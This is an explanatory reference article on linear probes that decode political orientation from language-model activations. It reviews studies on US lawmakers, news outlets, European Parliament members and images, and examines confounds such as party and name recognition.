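# Linear representations of political orientation in language models, and what probes can and cannot show

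## What a political direction in a model's activations would be

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found patterns in these activations that correspond to properties of the text, such as its sentiment, its language or the latitude of a city it names. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used the activations of three models to estimate how liberal or conservative US politicians are. They also shifted the political slant of the models' writing by altering the same activations.

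A political direction is a line through the space of a model's possible internal states, with states associated with liberal text towards one end and states associated with conservative text towards the other. Most research on such directions uses open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nearly all of it concerns politics in the United States. Finding a political direction does not by itself show that the model relies on it, let alone that the model has political views of its own. Those claims need other experiments.

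### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; in the essays that Kim and colleagues print, "advocates" is two tokens, "advoc" and "ates". The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model in the same family), and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Kim and colleagues write one layer's work, leaving out some normalization steps, as

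$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} Q_{\ell,h}\, x_{\ell,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\cdot)$$

Here $r_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $x_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer. An attention head moves information between tokens. At the word "said", a head might bring in information about the senator named earlier in the sentence. Each head's output is a vector shorter than the stream, and the matrix $Q_{\ell,h}$ maps it to the stream's length. The last term is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Its input is the stream plus what the heads have just added.

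After the final layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a learned vector for each possible next token, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Tokens with larger dot products are more probable.

An activation is any of these vectors at a given layer and token, so there are many places to look for a political direction. Kim and colleagues examined each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat separately. In *Persona Perspectives*, a study of models told to answer as a liberal or a conservative, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) mainly used the residual stream after layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the prompt. A direction found in one of these places may not exist in the other.

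### How a concept can be a direction

The idea is older than today's models. Word embeddings, which came into wide use in the 2010s, assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that differences between these vectors carried meaning. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". A gender vector could therefore be added to "king" to get a point near "queen", and the same worked for other pairs. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of one collection of such analogies and fewer than 30% of a larger one.

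Sociologists turned this arithmetic into a way to measure cultural associations. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) averaged the differences between pairs of opposed words, such as "rich" and "poor", to get an axis of social class, then looked at where other words fell along it. Comparing two cultures this way requires training separate embeddings on each culture's writing. A single language model is trained on text from many viewpoints, and its vector for a word depends on the surrounding words. In their study of language models, Kozlowski and colleagues therefore built each axis from activations, using ten pairs of opposed terms, and rebuilt it under each political persona to see whether it had moved.

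The idea of a political direction is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally states this hypothesis as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. This version is hard to test because it doesn't specify whether it covers every feature a network uses or only some. The claim that every feature is a direction is false, because researchers have found models that place the days of the week around a circle, which no single line can capture. But if only some features need to be directions, almost nothing could refute the hypothesis, as Lee and colleagues complain.

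Kim and colleagues count a concept as linearly represented if a linear probe, meaning a linear formula fitted to activations, predicts it accurately and more flexible non-linear probes do no better. Political orientation would fail this test if the linear probe predicted it poorly or if a non-linear probe did clearly better. The second result would suggest a curved or clustered arrangement that a line only approximates.

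A linear probe may match a flexible one partly because data are scarce, since a flexible probe needs more examples and Congress has a limited number of members. The choice of label also matters. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on Othello games, in which linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The activations had contained the information all along, but it was organized around whose stone it was rather than its color. A political probe could mislead in the opposite way, by scoring well on ideology when the model represents party membership, because the two nearly coincide in today's Congress.

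Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, using a simplified mathematical model, that the next-token objective and the training algorithm together favour linear representations of concepts. But their derivation covers only the last layer, where a dot product converts the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. Political probes do best in the middle layers, where the evidence for linear directions is experimental.

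### Probes, mean differences, steering and ablation

Suppose a researcher has activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each of $N$ politicians, and a numerical ideology score $y_i$ for each. Ridge regression, the method that Kim and colleagues use, looks for a vector of weights $\theta$ that makes the predictions $\theta \cdot x_i$ close to the scores. It picks the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

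The first part is the total squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, where $\lVert \theta \rVert$ is the length of $\theta$ and the researcher chooses the number $\lambda$. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred politicians, a probe fitted without the penalty could usually match any set of scores, even random ones. The penalty reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, so only a probe's accuracy on politicians left out of the fitting counts as evidence.

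If the label is a party rather than a score, the usual tool is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{conservative} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Fitting finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the correct labels most probable. The quantity $w \cdot x + b$ is the logarithm of the odds of "conservative", so moving $x$ a fixed distance along $w$ always multiplies those odds by the same factor.

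The mean-difference direction needs no fitting. Average the activations for conservative inputs, average those for liberal inputs, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{con}} - \bar{x}_{\text{lib}}$$

Kozlowski and colleagues' axes are of this type, since the average of ten paired differences equals the difference between the two averages.

Unlike those three methods, which only read activations, two others change them while the model runs. Steering replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where the size of $\alpha$ sets how far to push the activation and its sign sets which way. Ablation rescales $v$ to length 1 and replaces $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$, which removes only the part of the activation that lies along $v$. Values of $\alpha$ can't be compared directly across studies, because the studies scale it differently. Kim and colleagues use values from −30 to 30 and multiply them by the standard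 deviation of the head's activations, while Kozlowski and colleagues use 0.33 of the length of the residual stream.

The probe's weights and the mean difference are different kinds of object, not two estimates of the same direction, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we multiply the first entry of a head's output by ten and divide the matching column of $Q_{\ell,h}$ by ten, the two changes cancel, and the model writes exactly the same words. But the first entry of the mean difference is now ten times larger, while the probe's weight on that entry has to shrink to a tenth to give the same predictions. So the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best direction for changing it. Kim and colleagues steered with their probes' weights and found that this changed the text, which the probes' accuracy did not guarantee.

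### An example with five speakers

Real activations are too long to draw, so take a toy model whose activations have two entries, and four imagined speakers with known politics.

| Speaker | Politics | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ames | liberal | (0, 3) |
| Boyd | liberal | (2, 3) |
| Clay | conservative | (4, 7) |
| Dunn | conservative | (6, 5) |

The liberal average is (1, 3) and the conservative average is (5, 6), so the mean difference is (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $v$ = (0.8, 0.6). A speaker's score is the dot product of their activation vector with $v$, minus 5.1, which is halfway between the two groups' average dot products. Liberals then average −2.5 and conservatives +2.5.

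A fifth speaker, Ellis, has the activation (2, 4). The dot product is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.0 and the score is −1.1, which is left of centre but less so than the average liberal here. Steering with $\alpha$ = 2 moves Ellis to (2, 4) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, 5.2), and the score becomes +0.9. If the later layers use this direction, the toy model should now continue Ellis's speech more conservatively.

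Ablation gives (2, 4) − 4.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.2, 1.6). The dot product with $v$ is now zero, as it would be for any speaker, so the direction no longer distinguishes between speakers. In this example, zero corresponds to −5.1 on the scale above, which is further left than any of the four original speakers. To move a speaker to the political centre, an experimenter has to add the halfway value back along $v$ after deleting the component.

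Suppose the first entry in the example tracks politics and the second tracks how formally someone speaks. Clay and Dunn, the conservatives, also speak more formally, so the mean difference reflects both properties. A very formal liberal at (1, 8) therefore scores +0.5 and is classified as a conservative. Formality is a confound here, meaning a property that correlates with the label and can account for some or all of a probe's success. Nobody could tell from these four speakers which property accounts for the separation, because either entry alone separates the two groups perfectly.

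### Where the ideology scores come from

The scores $y_i$ in Kim and colleagues' probes are DW-NOMINATE scores, which run from about −1 to 1. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the scoring procedure in the 1980s. It calculates the scores from the record of who voted yea and who voted nay in Congress, without using the content of the bills.

Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, introduce the method with a legislature of three members. On the first vote, A and B vote yea and C votes nay. On the second, A votes yea and B and C vote nay. If the members are arranged on a line in the order A, B, C, a single cut separates the yeas from the nays on each vote, between B and C on the first and between A and B on the second. Only this order and its mirror image allow that, so the two votes are enough to identify B as the moderate.

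The full procedure gives every member an ideal point, the position that the member likes best, and gives every vote a yea position and a nay position. A member will probably vote for the nearer position, but may not, since people trade favours and change their minds. A computer then searches for the positions that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood estimation, the same reasoning by which someone who wins 10 of 100 plays on a slot machine estimates its chance of paying out at one in ten. With thousands of unknowns there is no simple formula, so the program starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Everson and colleagues include every roll call except those where the losing side was smaller than 2.5%. They insist that the results are estimates within a model of voting, not "true values".

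People add the labels "liberal" and "conservative" after the arithmetic is done, by looking at where the legislators fall. Voteview's *About the project*, written by the group that publishes the scores, describes liberal against conservative as the main dimension through most of American history, with a second dimension for issues that split the parties internally, such as slavery, currency and civil rights. The New Deal Congress of 1935–37 shows why a second was needed. In the sample that Everson and colleagues print, the Democrats of Mississippi and Massachusetts all fall on the liberal side of zero on the first dimension. On the second, all seven Mississippians score above 0.8 and everyone from Massachusetts is negative. In recent decades one dimension has accounted for most of the pattern in votes, which makes the first score a reasonable label for a probe.

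NOMINATE misplaces some members. Lewis (2026), in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, looks at the House that sat from 2019 to 2021, from which Kim and colleagues drew most of their lawmakers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, by reputation among the most left-wing members, ranks 29th most liberal of the 58 first-term Democrats with a score. She and three allies sometimes voted against their own party's bills, alongside nearly every Republican, and NOMINATE can only count those as conservative votes. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, analyzed the following Congress with a model that allows for protest votes. The group's six members in that Congress moved from between 56th and 187th most liberal into the top seven, while most other members hardly moved. Their main comparison uses a different scaling model from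 NOMINATE, and they find the distortion smaller with NOMINATE's own formula. The effect on a probe's evaluation is probably slight, but a probe that picked up Ocasio-Cortez's public reputation would place her well to the left of her official score, and the evaluation would count that as a mistake.

### Decodable, used, held

Political orientation is *decodable* from a model if a probe can read it from the activations. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on people or texts left out of the fitting, together with controls for confounds, such as formality in the toy example. If orientation is decodable, information about it is present at some point in the network. Finding a good deal of this information would not be surprising, since a model that has to continue a sentence beginning "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that" will predict better if it can use information about her politics.

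The orientation is *used* if the model's output depends on it, and a probe cannot establish that, however accurate it is. A head's output affects the rest of the model only through the matrix $Q_{\ell,h}$. If that matrix sends the political direction to zero, a probe on the head could be perfectly accurate even though the direction has no effect on the output. Interventions such as steering and ablation can provide evidence of use. If steering changes the slant of the text, the later layers respond to the direction when activations are pushed along it, perhaps further than they ever go in normal operation. A large push in many directions will change the text somehow, so steering should be compared with a push of equal length in a random direction. Ablation comes closer to testing whether the model depends on the direction in normal operation, but an ablation that has no effect is hard to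 interpret because the same information may reach the output by another route.

The orientation is *held* if it is the model's own stance and not that of someone it is imitating. Neither probing nor steering tests this directly. Kim and colleagues fitted their probes while the models were writing statements as particular lawmakers, so the probes measured the lawmakers' politics. Steering a model left and right with equal ease shows only that it can write from either side. Evidence for a held view would have to come from the model's behaviour when nobody has assigned it a role. Researchers would need to test whether its activations stay to one side of centre across different wordings and topics, whether they remain there when the model is told to play someone else, and whether training as an assistant put them there. Even then, whether the result counts as a political view depends on what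 one thinks a belief is.

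## Probes trained on named politicians and news outlets

### One probe for every attention head

For each of 552 politicians, Kim and colleagues wrote a prompt asking for a statement by that person, "a politician in the United States", and began the model's answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at the end of this text, before the model generated any text of its own. The prompts included no speeches or voting records and differed only in the name, so anything a probe detects about a lawmaker's politics must come from what the model associates with that name.

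The politicians are 449 House members and 102 senators from the 116th Congress (2019–2021), and the President. Kim and colleagues chose this Congress because it ended before September 2022, the cutoff for the Llama-2 models' pre-training data.

The study used three chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Vicuna is Llama-2 with different further training, so the three models are closer to two independent cases. Each model has 1,024 attention heads that each output a list of 128 numbers, and the study trained a separate ridge probe on each head's output.

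To test a probe, Kim and colleagues split the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276. They fitted the probe on one half and used it to predict the DW-NOMINATE scores of the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. They measured success by the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the predictions and the true scores rank the lawmakers.

| Model | Best head | Spearman, best head | Spearman, 32 best heads averaged |
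| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | layer 15, head 18 | 0.854 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | layer 16, head 3 | 0.846 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna-7b | layer 24, head 8 | 0.861 | 0.885 |

Many heads in these models predict ideology, not just one. Llama's tenth-best head still reaches a correlation of 0.837, and averaging the predictions of its 512 best heads, half of its total, gives 0.848. Many or most heads between about layer 10 and layer 20 have correlations near 0.8, and nine of Llama's ten best are in layers 14 to 18. Vicuna's best heads are less confined to the middle layers, with half of the top ten above layer 20. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model from outside the Llama family, and again found the predictive heads in the middle layers.

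The size of the ridge penalty has little effect on the results. Without a penalty, the best heads reach 0.815 to 0.828. At every other value Kim and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1,000, each model stays within about 0.03 of its best result. A probe on one head has 128 weights fitted to 276 lawmakers, so it has much less room to overfit than a probe on the whole residual stream.

### What the checks exclude

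These correlations don't show whether the relationship is linear, or whether the probes would have fitted almost any label. Kim and colleagues therefore tried a more flexible probe, then linear probes on deliberately corrupted labels. The table gives the best head's Spearman correlation, followed in brackets by R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions account for.

| Label and probe | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
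| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True scores, linear probe | 0.854 (0.82) | 0.846 (0.83) | 0.861 (0.83) |
| True scores, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Shuffled scores, linear probe | 0.152 (0.02) | 0.140 (0.03) | 0.156 (0.01) |
| Cubed scores, linear probe | 0.842 (0.61) | 0.841 (0.60) | 0.860 (0.63) |
| Sine of ten times the score, linear probe | 0.551 (0.30) | 0.534 (0.26) | 0.558 (0.30) |

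The non-linear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It did no better than the linear probe on Llama, slightly worse on Mistral and slightly better on Vicuna. With only 276 examples to learn from, it could have missed a subtle non-linear relationship.

Shuffling gives each lawmaker another lawmaker's score. A probe with no predictive power should average zero on these labels, but 0.15 is the best result from 1,024 probes. Treating the heads as independent, the best of 1,024 such probes would score roughly 0.14 by chance. The check therefore shows that the probes cannot fit arbitrary labels. It does not show that they are specific to ideology, because the shuffled scores are unrelated to anything the model could have learned about each lawmaker. A probe for a lawmaker's home state or age would be a harder comparison, and it might also do well.

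Cubing the lawmakers' ideology scores keeps their order but changes the distances between them, so the rank correlation barely changes, while R² falls from about 0.83 to about 0.61. This suggests that the original scale fits better, and so seems to support a linear representation of ideology.

But a probe that detected only party would show a similar drop. Suppose, for illustration, that the two parties are equal in size, their members average −0.4 and 0.5, and scores within each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Party then accounts for 90% of the variance in lawmakers' scores, but only 55% of the variance in the cubes of those scores. Cubing pulls the moderates of both parties toward zero and spreads out the extremes, so more of the variance comes from differences between moderates and extremists in the same party, which a party label doesn't capture.

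The sine transformation scrambles the order, since sin(10*y*) rises and falls several times as *y* goes from −1 to 1. The probes do much worse on it, but still far better than on shuffled labels. Party probably explains part of that advantage too. A typical Democrat's score of −0.4 becomes 0.76 and a typical Republican's score of 0.5 becomes −0.96, so the two still have opposite signs.

### How much of the correlation party could produce

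Since party could account for so much of these results, it would help to know how well the probes order lawmakers *within* each party. Kim and colleagues do not report this, but the overall correlation allows a rough estimate. The calculation below is this reference's own.

Suppose two parties have *n* members each, and we rank all 2*n* lawmakers from most liberal to most conservative, once by their true scores and once by their predicted scores. Suppose also that every Democrat is to the left of every Republican in both rankings. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, so we can split each rank into the average rank of the lawmaker's party and the lawmaker's distance from that average.

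For large *n*, the variance of the ranks 1 to 2*n* is $(2n)^2/12 = n^2/3$. The two party averages lie $n/2$ on either side of the overall average, which contributes $n^2/4$. The remaining $n^2/12$ is the spread within a party. If $w$ is the average of the two within-party Spearman correlations, then

$$\rho = \frac{n^2/4 + w \cdot n^2/12}{n^2/3} = 0.75 + 0.25\,w$$

A probe that separates the parties perfectly and orders their members at random therefore scores 0.75. Llama's 0.870 implies a *w* of about 0.48, Mistral's 0.864 about 0.46 and Vicuna's 0.885 about 0.54. So the probes seem to carry some information about who is moderate and who is extreme within a party, but much less than a score of 0.87 suggests.

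Assuming equal parties makes little difference, as a split of 53 to 47 only lowers the 0.75 to 0.747. The true scores also separate the parties almost completely. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, note that no senator of one party overlaps with the other on the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a related scaling method on 1,327 legislators from ten Congresses, also found the parties nearly separable on the main dimension. The weakest assumption is that the *predictions* separate the parties. If a probe places some Republicans among the Democrats, the order within the parties has to be better than 0.48 to make up the loss.

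Spearman's formula assigns tied lawmakers their average rank, so a predictor that gives every Democrat one score and every Republican another gets a correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or 0.866. Looking up each lawmaker's party would therefore do about as well on this measure as Llama's 32 best heads. For the probes, 0.75 is still the fairer baseline, because a ridge probe gives each lawmaker a slightly different score, and ranking turns even meaningless differences into a complete order.

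Within-party figures have been published for models' answers to direct questions. Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 every pair of senators from the 116th Congress (5,151 pairs), with each senator's party and state, and asked which was more conservative (or more liberal). They converted the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank players from the results of their games. The scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 over all senators, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. ChatGPT-3.5 clearly had information beyond party. But Kim and colleagues probed different models, and senators are better known than most members of the House.

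The drop from the overall figure to the within-party one also occurs outside the United States. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.963 between a language model's predictions for Swiss members of parliament and scores based on their votes. But the model placed the Social Democrats too far to the right and captured the differences among them less well than those within other parties.

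Some of the disagreement between the two scales within parties may be due to DW-NOMINATE. ChatGPT ranked Mitch McConnell the second most conservative senator, while DW-NOMINATE ranks him 38th. ChatGPT ranked Bernie Sanders among the two most liberal senators, while DW-NOMINATE places him nearer the centre, for the same reason as Ocasio-Cortez. Wu and colleagues compared both scales with a survey in which 1,110 political activists judged pairs of senators. ChatGPT's scale predicted the activists' judgments better, and adding DW-NOMINATE did not significantly improve the prediction.

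*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) classifies measures of this kind as closer to how people perceive politicians than to how politicians behave. Researchers could test whether the probes also reflect reputation by checking whether the probes' errors within each party lean towards the activists' ranking.

### The memorisation objection

Since only the name varies, the probes may show only that the models have memorised who these people are. Testing on lawmakers left out of the probe's training does not rule this out, because the language model's own training data very likely included text about most of them.

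Kim and colleagues themselves raise a narrow version of the objection, that the models may have stored the exact DW-NOMINATE scores, which are likely to be in the training data. The broad version is that the models have stored each lawmaker's party and public reputation, and that the probes retrieve these. If so, the activations would contain political information, but the direction would represent a fact attached to a few hundred famous names rather than liberal and conservative *views*.

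The narrow version, that the model memorized the DW-NOMINATE scores, is not very plausible. ChatGPT disagrees with DW-NOMINATE about senators like McConnell, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that it is not reproducing the scores. A 7-billion-parameter model has less capacity than ChatGPT to store exact scores for obscure members of the House. The broad version is harder to answer.

Kim and colleagues first responded by having the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, and applying the probes to each token as the model generated it. They coloured each token blue or red according to its score. With one of Mistral's best heads, the phrase "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" came out blue, and a description of abortion as the intentional termination of a human life came out red. No politician's name appears in these essays, so if the pattern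 is reliable, the probe is responding to more than names. Their conference slides show similar colouring for gun control and climate change.

Nobody can tell how reliable the colouring is from a handful of essays. Kim and colleagues call these results qualitative and leave a systematic evaluation to future work. The colours might follow each side's preferred vocabulary, or mentions of a camp ("pro-life advocates"), rather than the argument.

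The zero point on the probe's scale may also be unreliable. Across 90 essays per model, written without any instruction to take a side, the average token score was slightly conservative for all three models: 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama and 0.048 for Vicuna. But in the steering experiments, where the models wrote short statements on the same nine issues, Kim and colleagues found the unsteered text liberal on average. Both results may be right, since the prompts differed. Or zero on the probe's scale, which was fitted at the end of "In 2019, [name] said that", may not be the political centre in the middle of an essay. In that case, differences between token scores would be more trustworthy than whether a score is above or below zero.

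The second reply has numbers behind it. Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news outlets, has panels of at least three analysts, balanced between left, centre and right, score individual articles, and it combines these into a score for each outlet. Kim and colleagues took the 400 most popular US outlets and prompted the models for a statement from a news source, starting the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". They applied the 32 best probes without any retraining. The predictions correlated with the Ad Fontes scores at 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. (An appendix to the paper gives 0.765 for US news media and doesn't explain the difference.)

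A probe fitted only on lawmakers' names can also order news outlets by slant, so the direction is not specific to lawmakers. Outlets don't vote in Congress and so have no DW-NOMINATE scores to memorise, which rules out the narrow version of the objection, that the probe only recovers memorised scores.

A direction that meant "people call this conservative" would still transfer from lawmakers to news outlets, because the outlets are famous too. People often discuss online whether Fox News is conservative, as they do with Elizabeth Warren, and the Ad Fontes scores also measure how people perceive outlets. Separating reputation from content requires speakers without a reputation, such as invented politicians whom the prompt describes only by their positions, or text without its author's name, like the congressional tweets that *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) used to train its probes.

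Kim and colleagues also tested the probes on 411 political parties outside the United States, using left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a research database on party programmes. Predictions from Llama's US-trained probes had a correlation of 0.531 with those scores. Correlations by country ranged from 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom to negative values in some other countries. Each country has few parties, so any single figure could be due to chance, but the high-scoring countries named in the paper all have a great deal of English-language political writing. This pattern would fit probes that depend on how much text about a party was in the model's training data. It would also fit a direction that represents an Anglo-American idea of left and right, which applies poorly to other party systems.

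*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a student thesis at Brown University, tests the role of names more directly. It gave models the names of the same members of Congress but asked them only to reverse the characters, a task with no political content. Probes fitted to these activations still predicted DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached 0.771 in Llama-2-7b-chat (against 0.854 with the usual political prompt), 0.682 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (against 0.881) and 0.692 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (against 0.833).

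The control shows that a probe can decode information without any sign that the model is using it, since knowing a senator's politics doesn't help with spelling her name backwards. The scores are also close to the 0.75 that party alone could produce, so recognising a name and its party may be enough to explain them.

The political prompt adds between 0.08 and 0.20. Nourji suggests that the political framing contributes structure beyond name recognition, and concludes that the signal is at least partly tied to the politician's identity. A more mundane explanation for the gain is that the signal is harder to detect at the end of a spelling task, because the model is about to output letters.

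### Members of the European Parliament

Nourji's thesis mainly tested whether the method works for politicians outside the United States when the probes are trained on them from scratch. The political scientists Hix, Noury and Roland had applied the NOMINATE procedure to roll-call votes in the European Parliament, giving each member a left–right score comparable in kind to DW-NOMINATE. Nourji used the scores of 695 members from 15 countries who sat between 1999 and 2004, and changed only the institution and the year in the prompt. For comparison, he probed the three US Congresses from the same period.

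| Best head, Spearman | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congresses, 1999–2005 (range of three) | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Probes for the older Congresses do almost as well as those for the recent one, so the age of the European data cannot be the main reason for the gap. The European probes also generalise worse. The correlation for Llama-2's best head is 0.133 lower on the members left out than on those used for fitting, compared with a drop of 0.023 for the 2019–2021 Congress.

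Nourji offers several explanations but cannot choose between them. Members of the European Parliament probably appear less often in English text, much of the writing about them is in other languages, and the European left–right dimension may not match the American one. Llama-3.1's better result might reflect broader multilingual training, but Qwen-2.5 has similar coverage and does not do as well.

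The party calculation suggests that some of the American success may also come from American politics being an unusually easy target for a linear probe. In Congress, a model that knows only each lawmaker's party, usually one of two, gets to 0.75. The European Parliament has more groups, and a model would have to know both which group a little-known member belongs to and where that group stands.

Nourji then tested whether the same heads do well in both settings by correlating each head's score on Congress with its score on the European Parliament. The correlation was 0.85 for Llama-2, 0.92 for Llama-3.1 and 0.88 for Qwen-2.5. Correlations among the four Congresses were 0.95 to 0.99. Those between the name-reversal task and the political prompts were only 0.48 to 0.62, and those with shuffled labels stayed below 0.25. He reads this as evidence for a partly shared structure behind American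 and European ideology, but says it does not establish a shared mechanism.

Even the "shared structure" needs some caution. Nourji compared how well the heads score, not the directions of the probes, and two probes can work well on the same head while pointing in quite different directions. The American and European prompts also have almost identical wording and end on the same words, unlike the name-reversal prompt. Heads that gather information about the speaker to predict the next word after "said that" would rank highly for both parliaments, but they might rank just as highly for the speaker's age or profession. Probing a non-political attribute with the same "said that" prompt would test this.

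### Portraits and photographs

Another student thesis, for a master's degree at the University of Chicago, took the probes from names to pictures. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, worked with Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. Such a model cuts an image into patches, converts them into vectors of the same length as those for text tokens, and passes them through the same layers. A probe fitted on text can therefore give a score to each part of a picture. (An earlier conference paper by Zhang under nearly the same title deals with text tasks, and the image results come from the thesis.)

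Zhang fitted probes on the names of lawmakers in the same way as Kim and colleagues. He then showed the model 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress, asked it to describe each one in a sentence, and averaged the probe scores over all the patches of each portrait. These averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with DW-NOMINATE scores, so they account for about 29% of the variance in those scores. The figure isn't directly comparable to the rank correlations above. The strongest signals were often around the face, and the largest difference between the parties was near eye level.

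The obvious explanation is that the model recognises the faces, and Zhang accepts that this may be true of some. He argues that the result would still be informative, because the model would be mapping a face onto the same direction as the corresponding name. That seems right, but the portraits would then be another case of transfer between famous people. The model might also have picked up on sex, age, skin colour or clothing, which could differ on average between the two parties' members. Comparing lawmakers within each party, or using portraits of people who are not public figures, would help separate these possibilities.

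Zhang next scored 1,367 images that Democratic and Republican members of Congress had posted on Twitter since 2017, including rallies, graphics, memes and informal photographs. Each member's average score correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.58. Recognising the member's face can't explain the scores of images in which the member doesn't appear. But graphics and memes often contain words, which a model of this kind can read, and Zhang concedes that some of the posts may have been in the training data.

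Finally, Zhang ran the probe over 25,000 stock photographs from Unsplash. Dense cities, diverse crowds, Pride symbols and public transport scored as liberal, while open countryside, cattle, cowboys and petrol stations scored as conservative. The photographs have no political labels to check these scores against, and Zhang presents the results as qualitative material for forming hypotheses. They are weak evidence against the idea that the probe responds only to famous names, since it also separates images of ordinary things such as cattle and public transport. But they are equally compatible with a direction that tracks cultural stereotypes about who votes for whom.

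Zhang acknowledges that these probes don't separate ideology from party or from the recognition of prominent people. He proposes training a probe on party manifestos or other political text, then testing whether it can identify a politician's party from a name or a portrait. If it could, the shared direction would be hard to dismiss as a by-product of the model having learned who the politicians are.

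## Probes trained on political text, and the controls they need

The test that Zhang proposes requires a probe trained on political text. Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, built one for *The Amplifying Mirror*, though she did not test it on names. She trained it on 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. She gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the text of one tweet at a time, without the author's name.

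Tam preferred tweets to DW-NOMINATE scores because language models produce text, and voting scores contain no information about how partisans talk. Using tweets also means that the probes cannot simply rely on a named politician's reputation and must identify the party from the wording. But wording can reveal a party without expressing any political outlook, and a small group of people wrote all of these tweets.

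### Party at each layer of Llama 3.1

Tam trained a separate logistic regression probe on the residual stream at each layer, apparently at the last token of the tweet. She measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Layers | Cross-validated AUC |
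| --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 onwards | 0.92–0.945 |

At layer 18, where she later steered the model, the probe's scores have an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation tests each fifth of the data with a probe trained on the rest, so 0.935 is the better estimate of how the probe would do on new tweets. The difference is small because the probe has only 4,096 weights to fit to about 150,000 tweets.

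Cohen's *d*, the distance between the two parties' average scores divided by the spread within a party, is 1.94. If both parties' scores followed bell curves, this *d* would give an AUC of about 0.915. The reported AUC is higher, so the scores must be distributed differently.

Tam infers from the layer profile that the earliest layers capture little beyond surface cues in the words, that an abstract political representation gradually forms between layers 5 and 13, and that it stabilizes from layer 14. The profile also has a simpler possible explanation. In the earliest layers, the last token's vector represents little besides that token, which may be a fragment of a random string if the tweet ends with a link. Attention heads then add information from the earlier words, layer by layer. A probe on the last token would therefore improve with depth even if it detected nothing more abstract than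 which words the tweet contains.

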